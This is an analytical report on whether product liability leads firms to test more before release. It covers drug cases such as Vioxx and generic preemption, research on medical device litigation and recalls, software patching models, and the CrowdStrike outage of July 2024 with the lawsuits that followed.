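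Such a trial could have been a good investment. If it cost $20,000 for each of 6,200 patients, the total would be $124m. Cutting the chance of a $4.85bn settlement by three percentage points would have saved Merck more than that in expected costs. Before launch, however, a company would not know which of many possible side effects to look for, and a longer trial would also use up some of the time its patent protects it from competition.

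Merck did run larger trials that exposed the heart risk of Vioxx, but mainly to expand the drug's market. One compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients, to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. In 2000, this trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. Merck argued that naproxen might have protected the heart. The trial that led to the withdrawal tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. It compared the drug with a placebo, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the results.

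Part of the problem may have been that people ignored or hid known dangers. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* examined 15 drugs and one device that caused serious harm between 1997 and 2019. It concludes that in most of these cases, including Vioxx, the FDA overlooked the danger in its initial review or the maker hid data about it. Three companies, including the maker of Vioxx, paid a total of $1.7bn in criminal fines over four of the drugs, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious side effects. Because the study selected products that had caused serious harm, it does not show how common such conduct is.

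It is hard to find evidence that the settlement led companies to run longer or larger trials before approval. The clearest changes came from the government. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power to require studies and new warnings after a drug is on sale. In 2008, after concerns about the diabetes drug Avandia, the FDA told companies to rule out a large increase in heart risk before it would approve new diabetes drugs. The FDA's requirement made trials before sale larger, but it was a response to Avandia, not to the drug in the settlement.

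### Disclosure and ineffective warnings

In a RAND study, *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, Garber (2013) reviews earlier research and the history of several drugs that led to mass lawsuits, including Vioxx, Baycol and the diet pills known as fen-phen. Garber concludes that liability tends to discourage companies from withholding safety information from the FDA and doctors. But it also encourages them to issue warnings that do little good. A company can protect itself in court by listing every conceivable side effect, even if this makes the important ones harder for doctors to notice.

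Garber infers these effects mainly from companies' incentives, and could not determine whether the benefits of drug liability exceed its costs. Decades of lawsuits did not stop companies from selling drugs that led to thousands of claims in the 1990s and 2000s, though there might have been more such cases without liability.

The conclusion about disclosure is plausible because concealing a risk can be very expensive once lawyers obtain a company's documents. But admitting a risk is also expensive. Higgins and colleagues used sales data for all drugs sold in the United States and the United Kingdom to study what happened after the FDA changed the safety information on a drug's label. Sales volumes fell by an average of 16.9% within two years, ranging from 15.6% for the mildest changes to 36.3% for the most serious.

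They also estimate from share price movements that a label change reduced the company's value by $569m to $882m on average. Lost sales of the drug explained only about $186m of this. They attribute the rest to less innovation in future, but investors may also have expected lawsuits, so the figure does not isolate the loss that market forces alone would cause.

These losses give a company a strong commercial reason to find serious side effects before launch, but also a reason to delay warnings afterward. Higgins and colleagues note that a company may stall when discussing a new label with the FDA, although they do not know how often this happens. Liability for late warnings counters the incentive to delay, which may be more useful than any effect it has on trials.

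### Why one state's law has little effect on a national company

How much a drug company has to pay also depends on state law. Some states limit punitive damages, which courts award to punish serious misconduct. Many also limit what doctors have to pay for pain and suffering, known as non-economic damages. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2020) used these differences to study how liability affects the number of drugs doctors prescribe.

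When drug companies faced a greater risk of punitive damages, doctors prescribed less in states that capped non-economic damages and more in states that didn't. The 2014 working version of the paper, by Helland and colleagues, reports 5.2% fewer prescriptions per outpatient visit in states with caps and 7.4% more in states without them, before adjusting for other factors. The pattern remained after adjustment.

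They attribute the increase to a shift in who pays damages. When a patient can win large punitive damages from a drug company, the patient's lawyer may go easier on the doctor in return for testimony against the company. The doctor then has less to fear from prescribing a risky drug. The shift makes little difference to doctors in states where caps on non-economic damages already protect them.

The study measures prescriptions, but its model also implies that any effect of liability on testing would depend on the average liability across all states, because a company develops a drug once and sells it nationwide. If a state with 5% of the company's sales doubled its liability and the other states kept theirs the same, the average would rise by only 5%. As with lemon laws, comparing strict and lenient states would therefore probably miss any effect on testing.

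### Brand-name and generic drugs

The Supreme Court has created a sharper difference in liability between companies that develop drugs and companies that copy them. A generic drug is a copy that other firms may sell once the original's patent expires. Its maker does not have to repeat the original safety trials, but must show that the copy works in the body in the same way and must use the same label as the original.

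*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned the brand-name nausea drug Phenergan. A clinic injected it into a vein in the arm of Diana Levine, a musician, and some of it entered an artery. Levine developed gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not prohibit the method of injection. A jury awarded Levine $6.7m against Wyeth, the drug's maker.

Wyeth argued that federal law barred the claim because the FDA had approved the label. The Court disagreed, six to three. FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, and Wyeth had learned of 20 similar incidents before Levine's injury. The company could therefore have obeyed both state and federal law. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court had barred most suits over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, but it relied on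 a clause that has no counterpart in the law on prescription drugs.

The result was different in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). Two patients had taken a generic version of the stomach drug Reglan for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes uncontrollable movements. They argued that the label should have given a stronger warning. *FDA preemption of conflicting state drug regulation* points out that the FDA added its most prominent type of warning in 2009, after the patients had become ill. The Court ruled five to four that they could not sue, because a generic maker cannot change its label on its own. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Court also barred a claim that a generic drug was defectively designed.

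Patients who take a brand-name drug can sue over an inadequate warning, while those who take the generic usually cannot. Generics accounted for nearly 80% of American prescriptions in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service. That year, the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers strengthen warnings on their own, which would have weakened the case for shielding them from these lawsuits. The FDA argued that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to monitor their drugs. It withdrew the proposal in 2018.

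This split looks like a good opportunity to measure how liability affects safety, but there may be no study that uses it that way. Researchers could compare drugs by generics' market share in 2011. Comparing a brand-name drug with its own generic version would not work, because both must carry the same warnings. If liability encourages monitoring, new warnings should have appeared more slowly after the *Mensing* ruling for drugs that most patients took in generic form. The researchers would have to adjust for each drug's age, since older drugs are more likely to have generic versions and their main risks are better known.

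Such a study would show how liability affects monitoring and warnings after sale. It would provide little evidence about testing before release, because the brand-name company finished the original safety trials years before any generic maker entered the market.

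## Medical devices

Every new drug goes through clinical trials, but many medical devices reach American patients without any. Device makers have more say over how much they test, so lawsuits could affect their testing more than they affect drug companies' trials.

Device makers launch fewer new products of the kind in dispute while they are fighting a major product-liability case, and the ones they do launch seem to cause fewer serious injuries. However, much of the slowdown seems to come from companies waiting for the case to end, and none of the studies measures testing directly.

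### Two routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices (Class III), such as pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, need full premarket approval, which requires laboratory and clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Makers of Class II devices, such as X-ray machines and fetal monitors, usually need only 510(k) clearance. They must show that the device has the same intended use and technological characteristics as one already on the market. Most Class I products, such as dental floss, need no review.

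Clearance costs firms much less than approval and is far more common. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms that put the average cost of meeting the FDA's requirements at $24m for clearance and $75m for approval. Between 1995 and 2020, firms filed 86,856 new applications for clearance and 888 for full approval.

The FDA probably requires a pacemaker to be safer than its manufacturer would otherwise make it, as it usually does with drugs. For a cleared device, the FDA's minimum may be well below the level of safety a firm would choose if it feared lawsuits. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, judged in 2011 that clearance was not enough to assure safety.

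### New products during a lawsuit

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020, focusing on multidistrict litigation, a procedure that brings similar cases from different federal courts before one judge. Their data cover 37 of these litigations, with 215,483 cases against 16 of the firms. Such litigations are rare and affected only 28 of the study's 2,089 product categories, but a firm facing one received an average of 913 new cases a year.

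For each firm, category and year, Galasso and Luo recorded whether the firm had applied to the FDA to sell a new product. They compared a firm's applications in a category during litigation with its applications in the same category in other years, allowing for industry-wide trends and the number of reported injuries and malfunctions. In categories that drew lawsuits at some point, firms filed at least one application in 37% of the years without litigation. During litigation, the figure was about 16 percentage points lower, a drop of roughly 40%.

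The drop in applications came quickly and lasted as long as the litigation, about seven years on average. Applications then recovered within about two years. Filings by other firms selling the same kind of device also fell, by about 6 percentage points, even though nobody had sued those firms.

The defendants launched as many products as before in closely related categories, and slightly more in other parts of the same medical specialty. They also kept patenting at least as much in the technologies under dispute. If the lawsuits had left them short of money or engineers, they would probably have cut research too.

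The 40% figure may be too high. When Galasso and Luo compared litigated products only with the same firm's products in the same narrow area of technology, the drop was much smaller, at about 7 percentage points in the tables for the version published in 2026.

### Hidden injury reports and *Riegel v. Medtronic*

Bad publicity about a device might both attract lawyers and put off buyers, so new products could have become less attractive even if nobody had sued. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for reasons unrelated to demand why some devices drew more lawsuits than others. They found two, both in how the FDA regulates devices.

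Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving their devices, and the reports normally go into a public database that lawyers search for potential cases. In the 1990s, the FDA had about 15 people reviewing thousands of reports a month, so it let the makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead. The summaries did not fit the format of the public database, and the FDA kept them in a separate one that it did not release. By the time the FDA ended the programme in June 2019, after a news report, it had received 5.8 million reports this way, compared with 8.2 million in the public database over the same period.

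Each extra 1,000 public reports about a firm's products in a category raised the chance of litigation that year by about 0.4 percentage points, roughly doubling the average chance. Reports hidden from the public under an FDA programme made no difference. This is more likely because lawyers could not see them than because they were too mild to interest lawyers. FDA rules kept deaths and some serious injuries out of the programme, but 39% of the hidden reports involved serious harm, a slightly higher share than in the public database. A firm has less reason to test for failures that lawyers are unlikely to discover.

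The other source of variation was *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the 2008 ruling that barred most state-law suits over fully approved devices. The bar covers the aspects of a device that the FDA has reviewed, which usually include its design. Patients can still sue over cleared devices, because clearance does not impose specific federal safety requirements on each device. After the ruling, the annual chance of litigation over fully approved devices fell by about 3 percentage points relative to high-risk cleared ones.

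Some lawsuits over approved devices continued, often because lawyers argued that the manufacturer had made the device badly. These lawsuits were no longer associated with a drop in new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that claims about manufacturing faults affect the next design less, which seems plausible.

Both sources of variation confirm that lawsuits reduce new products, but they reveal little about the size of the effect. The three published estimates based on them imply that litigation lowers the annual chance of an application by 72 to 341 percentage points, which is impossible when the chance was only 37% to begin with. The *Riegel* comparison is weaker still because the ruling also reduced what firms expected to pay in future, which could have encouraged new products even from firms that nobody was suing.

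### Whether the new devices were safer

Galasso and Luo measured safety by counting the reports that each firm's new devices later generated and by searching patent titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure". The table compares devices and patents from during and after litigation with those from before it. The percentages are approximate conversions of logarithmic estimates.

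| Measure | During litigation | After litigation |
|---|---|---|
| All later reports about new devices | 60% lower | 92% lower |
| Later reports of injury or death | 75% lower | 98% lower |
| Share of reports involving injury or death | 21 points lower | 47 points lower |
| Chance of filing a safety patent in a given year | 3.1 points higher | No clear change |
| Safety patents as a share of all patents | 1.7 points higher | No clear change |

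The falls in injuries are so large that safer devices probably don't explain all of them. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so a device that sold badly would look safe. Doctors may also have avoided these devices for their sickest patients. Publicity about a lawsuit may have prompted patients to report injuries from the older devices, which would make the newer ones look safer by comparison.

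As with car recalls, regression to the mean probably explains some of the improvement, because devices that draw lawsuits are likely to be worse than their manufacturer's usual standard.

The patent results avoid these problems, although they are modest. About 6.6% of the firms' medical patents were safety-related, so an increase of 1.7 percentage points is noticeable. The increase suggests that engineers paid more attention to safety during a case, but not necessarily that they tested more.

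### More testing, delay or selection

If firms launch fewer devices and those devices are safer, they may be testing each one for longer. They may also be postponing launches until the lawsuit ends, or dropping their riskier projects, which would reduce injuries even if they tested the rest no more than before.

Galasso and Luo's model shows why a lawsuit could encourage a firm to replace a device. If replacing it with a safer one requires extra research, a lawsuit makes the replacement more likely when

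U × (Δ + ρL) > R

where U is the number of users, Δ is the fall in what each would pay for the old device, ρ is the chance that a user of the old device makes a claim, L is the cost of a claim and R is the extra research cost. Suppose there are 100,000 users, the old device loses $100 of its value to each, and each has a 1% chance of making a $50,000 claim. The lawsuit then makes replacement worth $60m more to the firm, and the extra research could include a great deal of testing.

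However, the model leaves out the legal risk that a new design, like a recall, may look like an admission of fault. States differ on whether a jury can hear about a redesign, and the patients' lawyers may find other ways to use it. Defence lawyers therefore advise firms to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that this was a real concern.

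In the example, the risk could easily cancel the benefit. At 913 new cases a year, a firm would face about 6,400 cases after seven years. If the redesign added $10,000 to the cost of settling each case, the firm would pay $64m more and would do better to wait.

Applications stayed low until the litigation ended, in long cases as well as short ones, which suggests that many firms were waiting for it to end. If they had been spending longer on tests, they should have begun filing again once the tests were complete, even if the case was still going. Firms that nobody had sued also filed fewer applications, and fear of admitting a defect cannot fully explain why. They may have been waiting to learn what courts and the FDA would regard as safe enough.

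At the estimated rates, a firm in litigation for seven years files for a new product in about one fewer year than it otherwise would. Most of Galasso and Luo's estimates show applications returning to their earlier level after the case but not rising above it. If firms had only postponed products, applications would normally have surged at that point, so firms probably dropped some products altogether. Part of the improvement in safety therefore likely comes from selection in which products firms pursue.

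A better study would examine the tests directly, by checking whether firms that have been sued report longer or larger tests in the device summaries that accompany their FDA applications.

Even that would measure the effect of being sued, but before a first release what matters is the prospect of being sued. Galasso and Luo cite two studies of that prospect's effects. In the 1980s, large American firms that paid more for liability insurance also spent more on research. Later, when states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, inventors in those states patented fewer medical devices. Both results suggest that expected liability encourages research into safer products, although research spending and patents are again only indirect evidence of testing.

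### Removing review while increasing liability

Rogers studied the opposite of the change in *Riegel*. In 1998, the FDA moved a group of devices from Class II to Class I, so manufacturers no longer needed clearance to sell them. But they could also no longer cite FDA clearance as a defence in court, which, according to Rogers, increased their expected liability.

Compared with similar devices, the deregulated ones caused 61–71% fewer hospitalisations a year, and inventors became roughly twice as likely to file a patent emphasising safety. The improvement came mainly from large firms. Among small firms, the share of claims that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. Rogers found no change in safety after a 2015 deregulation, when manufacturers had no such defence to lose.

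This is the best evidence here that firms can improve safety without a regulator's review if they expect to pay for harm. Large and small firms differed as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts, so liability probably explains at least part of the improvement.

There are two reasons for caution. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance did not generally protect a device from state lawsuits, so it is unclear how much protection manufacturers had left to lose two years later. The FDA also chose devices with relatively few reported injuries. Rogers found no consistent change in safety, and a possible rise in hospitalisations, when the FDA moved riskier devices from full approval to clearance. Liability might therefore replace review for familiar, low-risk products but not for new or dangerous ones.

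### Recalls and rival firms

Recalls are smaller shocks than mass lawsuits and far more common. In *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) used FDA records of device approvals and recalls from 2003 to 2015 to measure how long firms took to submit their next product. After a recall, the firm responsible took longer, mainly with products of the same kind, while its competitors submitted products for clearance sooner.

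Ball and colleagues give the example of Guidant, which recalled several implantable defibrillators in 2005 after patients died. It did not submit another new defibrillator to the FDA for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession.

The typical delay is much shorter. In another version of the study, the researchers estimate that a single recall delayed a firm's new products by up to 43 days, which could cost it more than $10m in revenue. Large increases in competitors' recalls sped up new products by over two weeks, but only at publicly traded firms and those with a broad range of products.

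The researchers also checked whether the time firms took to submit a product after a recall predicted its quality, and found no evidence that it did. They concluded that recalls distracted firms more than they helped them learn. If firms had spent the extra weeks on useful tests, the slower products should have been better. The lack of a link is not conclusive, since quality is hard to measure, but it contrasts with the small improvement in reliability that followed large car recalls.

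Competitors sped up after a recall but slowed down during litigation. Galasso and Luo suggest that a recall mainly creates an opening in the market, whereas a mass lawsuit also creates uncertainty for everyone selling the same kind of device. The faster firms may have cut testing short to take advantage of the opening, or they may have moved engineers from other projects.

### Publicity about CT scanners

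Firms can also become more careful when buyers do, even without a recall. In October 2009, a medical centre in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. The hospital had used the wrong scanner settings. The news drew wide coverage, and other overdoses came to light.

In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that patents on controlling radiation and detecting faults then more than doubled relative to other patents for radiation devices. Firms also launched more new products, particularly ones that emphasised radiation safety. Some changes were simple, such as alerts that warn the operator about a high dose. Others used a different way of constructing images that allowed much lower doses. The industry had known about this method for years but had not used it.

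Companies whose scanners had not been involved responded too. Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, and hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT machines. Buyers wanted safer scanners and could see which ones had the new features, so firms had a commercial reason to develop those features. Buyer demand could also explain some of the safety patents that firms file during lawsuits, since mass litigation attracts publicity too.

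New safety features are easier to sell than more thorough testing, which buyers cannot see. But the FDA may have added some scrutiny. In an appendix to *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2020) report that the agency took substantially longer to approve radiation devices after the accidents.

### Who in the supply chain pays

Liability can encourage testing only if it falls on a firm that can test the product. In the CT case, the hospital made the error, but the manufacturers could design a scanner that warned against it. With medical implants, liability fell on companies that supplied the raw materials and had little control over the finished product.

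Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants developed serious problems. Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied a polymer used in them. Suppliers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. DuPont and other suppliers had sold materials to device makers on the understanding that the suppliers were not responsible for testing the implants or deciding whether they were safe.

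Suppliers of implant materials responded to the risk of lawsuits by leaving the market. Suppose a company earns $200,000 a year from selling material for implants and faces a 1% annual chance of lawsuits that would cost it $50m. Lawsuits would cost it an expected $500,000 a year, more than it earns from the material, so it is better off giving up the business. Staying would make sense only if it could greatly reduce the risk, which would mean testing implants that other firms design and make.

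Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that patents for implants fell by 36% after 1990 compared with those for other medical devices. This figure excludes jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of the lawsuits, so the lawsuits affected many unrelated products. American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which had better access to other suppliers. Patents on the polymers used in implants did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of its business.

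In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing or producing the implant. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. This timing fits Galasso and Luo's explanation, though they do not claim to have measured the act's effect precisely.

The act leaves liability with the firms that design implants and can test them. This gives a large manufacturer a reason to look for defects before sale. The incentive is much weaker for a firm like Vitek, which had too little money to pay damages, and patients injured by such a firm's implants can usually no longer recover damages from its suppliers.

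## Software patches and software liability

A software company can fix every copy of its product with a single patch, and sending that patch to millions of users costs little more than sending it to one. Recalling twice as many cars, by contrast, costs about twice as much. Software companies have also faced little liability for their mistakes. Their licences usually disclaim most of it, and product-liability law mainly covers injuries and damage to property, whereas software failures more often waste customers' time and lose them business.

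Economic models predict that companies release software earlier and with more bugs when patching is cheap, which can benefit users. Most of the evidence is about how fast companies fix flaws, not how much they test. The security company CrowdStrike expanded its testing after a faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024, but it announced the changes within three weeks, before any court had ruled on a claim.

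### Releasing early and patching later

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a company that decides when to release a program and how much to invest in patching it afterwards. In their model, a company that invests more in patching can enter the market earlier.

Suppose a program has a serious bug that three more months of testing would remove. The delay would cost each user $3 in lost use. If the company releases the program now, the bug will cost each user $1 before a patch arrives, and the patch will cost $2m to write. Users pay less for a late or faulty program, so assume the company bears all these costs. The last column shows a physical product with the same fault, which costs the maker $4 per unit to repair.

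| Users | Test for three more months | Release now and patch | Release now and repair each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $1.5m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| 800,000 | $2.4m | $2.8m | $4m |
| 2 million | $6m | $4m | $10m |
| 10 million | $30m | $12m | $50m |

Once the program has more than 1 million users, releasing it early and patching it is cheaper than testing, whereas for the physical product testing is cheaper however many units the maker sells. The version of *Sell First, Fix Later* published in 2006 likewise concludes that, for comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling a physical good would, but invests more in support afterwards.

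Higher sales favour patching in this example because a patch has a fixed cost, while the main cost of testing is delay, which grows with the number of users. This is the opposite of the output effect discussed earlier, where higher sales encouraged testing because the test had a fixed cost and protected more units.

In the model, a software monopolist also releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. The example suggests that this happens because a monopolist charges a high price, so fewer people buy the program than could benefit from it. Suppose 2 million people could benefit but only 800,000 buy. With 800,000 users, testing is $400,000 cheaper than releasing early and patching, so the monopolist delays the release. If all 2 million had the program, releasing early and patching would be $2m cheaper.

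Arora and colleagues' 2003 version also models two competing companies. The company that offers customers more value always releases its product earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and get better patches. A researcher who counted only the bugs at release would therefore rank the better product lower.

This defence of early release is weaker for security flaws, because some of the harm falls on people who never bought the program. As Lam points out, attackers can use infected computers to send spam or host fraudulent websites. Suppose each copy in the example causes another $3 of harm to outsiders before the patch arrives. With 2 million users, early release then costs society $10m, compared with $6m for testing. The company still releases early because it bears only $4m of the $10m.

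Patches, like car recalls, are also a poor substitute for testing if many users ignore them. *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2016) cites a report in which the security firm Symantec found unpatched vulnerabilities in more than 75% of the websites it scanned in 2015.

### Software that the vendor runs itself

Many companies now run their software on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) compares such a vendor with one whose customers run the program themselves. In its model, the vendor of hosted software releases it earlier and with more defects, even though that vendor has to deal with more of the trouble when the program fails. It also patches a smaller share of the defects and makes a larger profit.

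Hosting could have this effect by lowering the total cost of defects. Suppose a defect costs the vendor $200,000 and customers $800,000 when customers run the program themselves. If customers expect such defects and pay less for the program, the vendor in effect bears the full $1m. Hosting might reduce the total to $400,000, $320,000 of it paid directly by the vendor, because one team can deal with the problem for everyone. The vendor's direct costs would rise, but the defect would reduce its profit by $400,000 instead of $1m, so it would have less reason to delay the release.

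In the model, hosted software has more defects after patching than software that customers run themselves. Even so, it may have fewer defects than would be best for society, because removing the last few can cost more than leaving them in.

### How full liability distorts the balance

Neither of these models examines what happens when the law makes a vendor pay for its users' losses. Lam's model, mentioned earlier, does. The vendor chooses s, the program's security at release, and b, the chance that it finds a flaw before attackers do. In simplified form, its expected cost is

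c(s) + m(b) + p(s) × (the vendor's own damage + λ × users' damage)

where c is the cost of security before release, m is the cost of looking for flaws afterwards, and p is the probability of an attack, which falls as s rises. Users' damage is smaller if the vendor finds the flaw first and they protect themselves. The law makes the vendor pay a share λ of that damage, so λ = 1 means full liability.

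The cost to society is then

the vendor's cost under full liability + b × G

where G is what users spend on protecting themselves once the vendor announces a flaw, for instance by testing and installing a patch. Even a fully liable vendor ignores G, so it searches for flaws too much. Because it expects to find more of them later, it also spends too little on security before release, like the firm in the earlier example that ignored the time its customers lost to a recall.

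Suppose a program has a flaw that would let attackers do $10m of damage. The vendor can spend $5m to find the flaw and issue a patch that prevents all the damage, but users would spend $7m worth of time installing it. If the vendor is liable for all the damage, it will spend the $5m to avoid paying $10m. Society loses $2m, because finding the flaw and patching it cost $12m in total and prevent only $10m of damage.

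A regulator could correct the underinvestment with a security standard. Lam assumes that the regulator can check whether a program resists known attacks but cannot easily judge how hard a vendor is looking for unknown flaws. Even with the right standard, a vendor would search too much for unknown flaws if it were fully liable and too little if it had no liability. The best combination in the model is therefore a standard with partial liability. In the example, the vendor would stop the wasteful search if it had to pay less than half of the damage.

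Another solution is to make the vendor pay for users' precautions as well as their damage. In the 2014 version, Lam finds that this would remove both distortions without a standard. But a court would struggle to work out how much time customers had spent on patches.

The model leaves out prices, so its users cannot pay more for a safer program. It is also less relevant to vendors whose licences exclude most liability, since they are more likely to do too little of everything than to patch too much. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Lam quotes, argued in 2007 that vendors should not bear all the liability for insecure software, but complained that network owners bore the entire cost.

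### How quickly vendors release patches

Researchers can measure repair more easily than testing because public databases record software flaws and vendors announce their patches. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) used such records in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* to study how long vendors took to release a patch. Vendors patched flaws faster when they faced legislative pressure. They also patched flaws that could expose or alter data faster than flaws that could make a system unavailable. This may be because laws punish data leaks more than outages, or because customers care more about leaks.

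Public disclosure of a flaw gives the vendor a reason to patch it quickly, because attackers also learn of it. Disclosure can also harm users who are still waiting for the patch. Lam cites a 2006 study by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, which found that disclosure led to more frequent attacks in some cases.

Several vendors often share the same flaw, for example because they use the same code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors. The time a vendor took to release a patch depended on how many direct rivals shared the flaw and how many vendors in other markets did. Vendors in other markets probably matter because the first patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, exposing the customers of slower vendors.

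These studies show that outside pressure affects how vendors handle flaws after release, but they do not measure how many flaws a program had at release or how much the vendor had tested it. If a company that expects to patch quickly also releases earlier, as Arora, Caulkins and Telang predict, a law that speeds up patching could reduce testing before release. A hurried patch may also introduce new flaws.

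### Console games before and after online updates

Console games seem a good way to measure how patching affects quality at release. Studios once had little chance to fix a game after printing the discs, but now they can send players an update on the day it goes on sale. However, there may be no study comparing the quality of games at release before and after this change.

The available evidence is mostly opinion. Tom's Guide argues that online updates tempt developers to release unfinished games, and quotes a market analyst who saw little sign that buyers avoided games with bugs. A source quoted by the trade publication MCV called release-day patches "industry-accepted" and said developers would always use all the time available to improve a game.

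Looking only at the discs could therefore be misleading. If a studio keeps testing between printing the discs and the release date, the disc may have more bugs than it once would have, while a player who downloads the update gets a better-tested game. A fair comparison would need to examine both the disc version and the updated one. It could use games released at the same time on an older console that can't download updates and a newer one that can, though games for newer consoles are often more complex.

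Buyers' attitudes may limit how unfinished a game can be at release. GamesIndustry.biz's *The costs of buggy game launches are mounting* describes the heavily promoted Cyberpunk 2077 as unplayable until a large patch 15 months after launch, and argues that the public is losing patience with such releases. In a YouGov poll, 58% of American gamers said they would rather wait for fixes before playing a game they were excited about, but nearly a third said they would play as soon as possible. If those who say they would wait actually do, a studio loses early sales when it releases a game in poor condition, even though it pays no damages.

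### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. The company frequently updates Falcon's detection rules without changing the program's code. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Fast updates normally make faults cheap to fix, but they also allowed CrowdStrike to send this fault to millions of computers at once.

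CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got past its tests:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. Engineers ran 12 automated test cases. All of them had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning that any value would match, so Falcon never needed the missing value.
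3. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard in that field, and they worked.
4. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a specific condition in the 21st field. Its checking tool approved the rule because the tool, too, relied on the definition with 21 fields.
5. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

A single test with a specific condition in the 21st field could have exposed the mismatch. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule using one example, but it did not stress-test each later rule.

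The patch also took more work than usual. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so they could not download a corrected file and someone had to repair them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online.

#### What CrowdStrike changed

On August 6, CrowdStrike published its analysis with a list of changes, some already in place and others due later that month. The table shows the main changes and the stage of an update at which each applies.

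| Change | Stage |
|---|---|
| Check that the number of fields matches the number of values when building Falcon | Before release |
| Test every field with specific conditions as well as wildcards | Before release |
| Test every new rule, not just the first of its type | Before release |
| Send a rule to successively larger groups of computers, and withdraw it if problems appear | During release |
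| Let customers choose when and where to install new rules | During release |
| Prevent Falcon from reading a value that does not exist | In use |

CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code and began an independent review of its quality process, from development to release. Several of CrowdStrike's changes are clearly tests before release, unlike most of what GM and Ford did after their recalls. This is the company's own account, but it is unusually specific about which tests were missing and which it added.

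It is less clear whether the prospect of damages caused the changes. CrowdStrike developed the check on the number of fields on the day of the outage. Shareholders and airline passengers had sued by the time it published its analysis, but Delta, its most prominent opponent in court, did not sue until October. The company also had to convince customers that it was safe to keep using Falcon, which may have been enough to make it act.

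Cost doesn't explain why CrowdStrike lacked the test either, since it would have been very cheap to run. The economic argument for liability assumes that a firm knows which tests would find which defects. CrowdStrike apparently overlooked this one, and the threat of higher damages would have helped only if it had led someone to look for gaps in the tests.

Releasing updates in stages can catch faults that nobody has thought to test for. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the computers that crashed, it could have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines. But a staged release delays everyone else's protection against new attacks, so a company has to weigh speed against safety. Liability could plausibly affect that decision.

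#### The lawsuits

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual report filed in March 2026, says that a federal court in Texas dismissed a shareholder suit against the company in January 2026 and that the shareholders did not appeal. The suit accused CrowdStrike of making false or misleading statements to investors, so even a win would not have compensated customers for the outage.

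Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance over delayed and cancelled flights, but the same court dismissed their case in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike, the court ruled that the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law, preempts state-law claims related to airline services. The act therefore protected a software company even though it is not an airline. The passengers' appeal was still pending in March 2026.

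Delta's suit comes closest to an ordinary product-liability case. The airline sued in a Georgia court in October 2024 for gross negligence, breach of contract and a product defect under strict liability, among other claims. The court dismissed part of the case in May 2025, and the two sides were still gathering evidence on the rest in March 2026.

Other customers may have recovered their losses without a trial. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer refused to pay United Airlines for the outage, arguing that third parties had already compensated the airline in full. The article does not identify the third parties. CrowdStrike had made settlement offers to some customers but described the total as immaterial and said its insurance would cover all of it.

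The incident cost CrowdStrike about $60m in the year to January 2025 and $118m in the following year, after insurance. The total of $178m is about $21 for each computer that crashed, and about 3.4% of the $5.25bn in annual recurring revenue that CrowdStrike reported for January 2026. The total could change, and in August 2026 CrowdStrike was still listing costs or recoveries from the incident as a separate item in its financial guidance.

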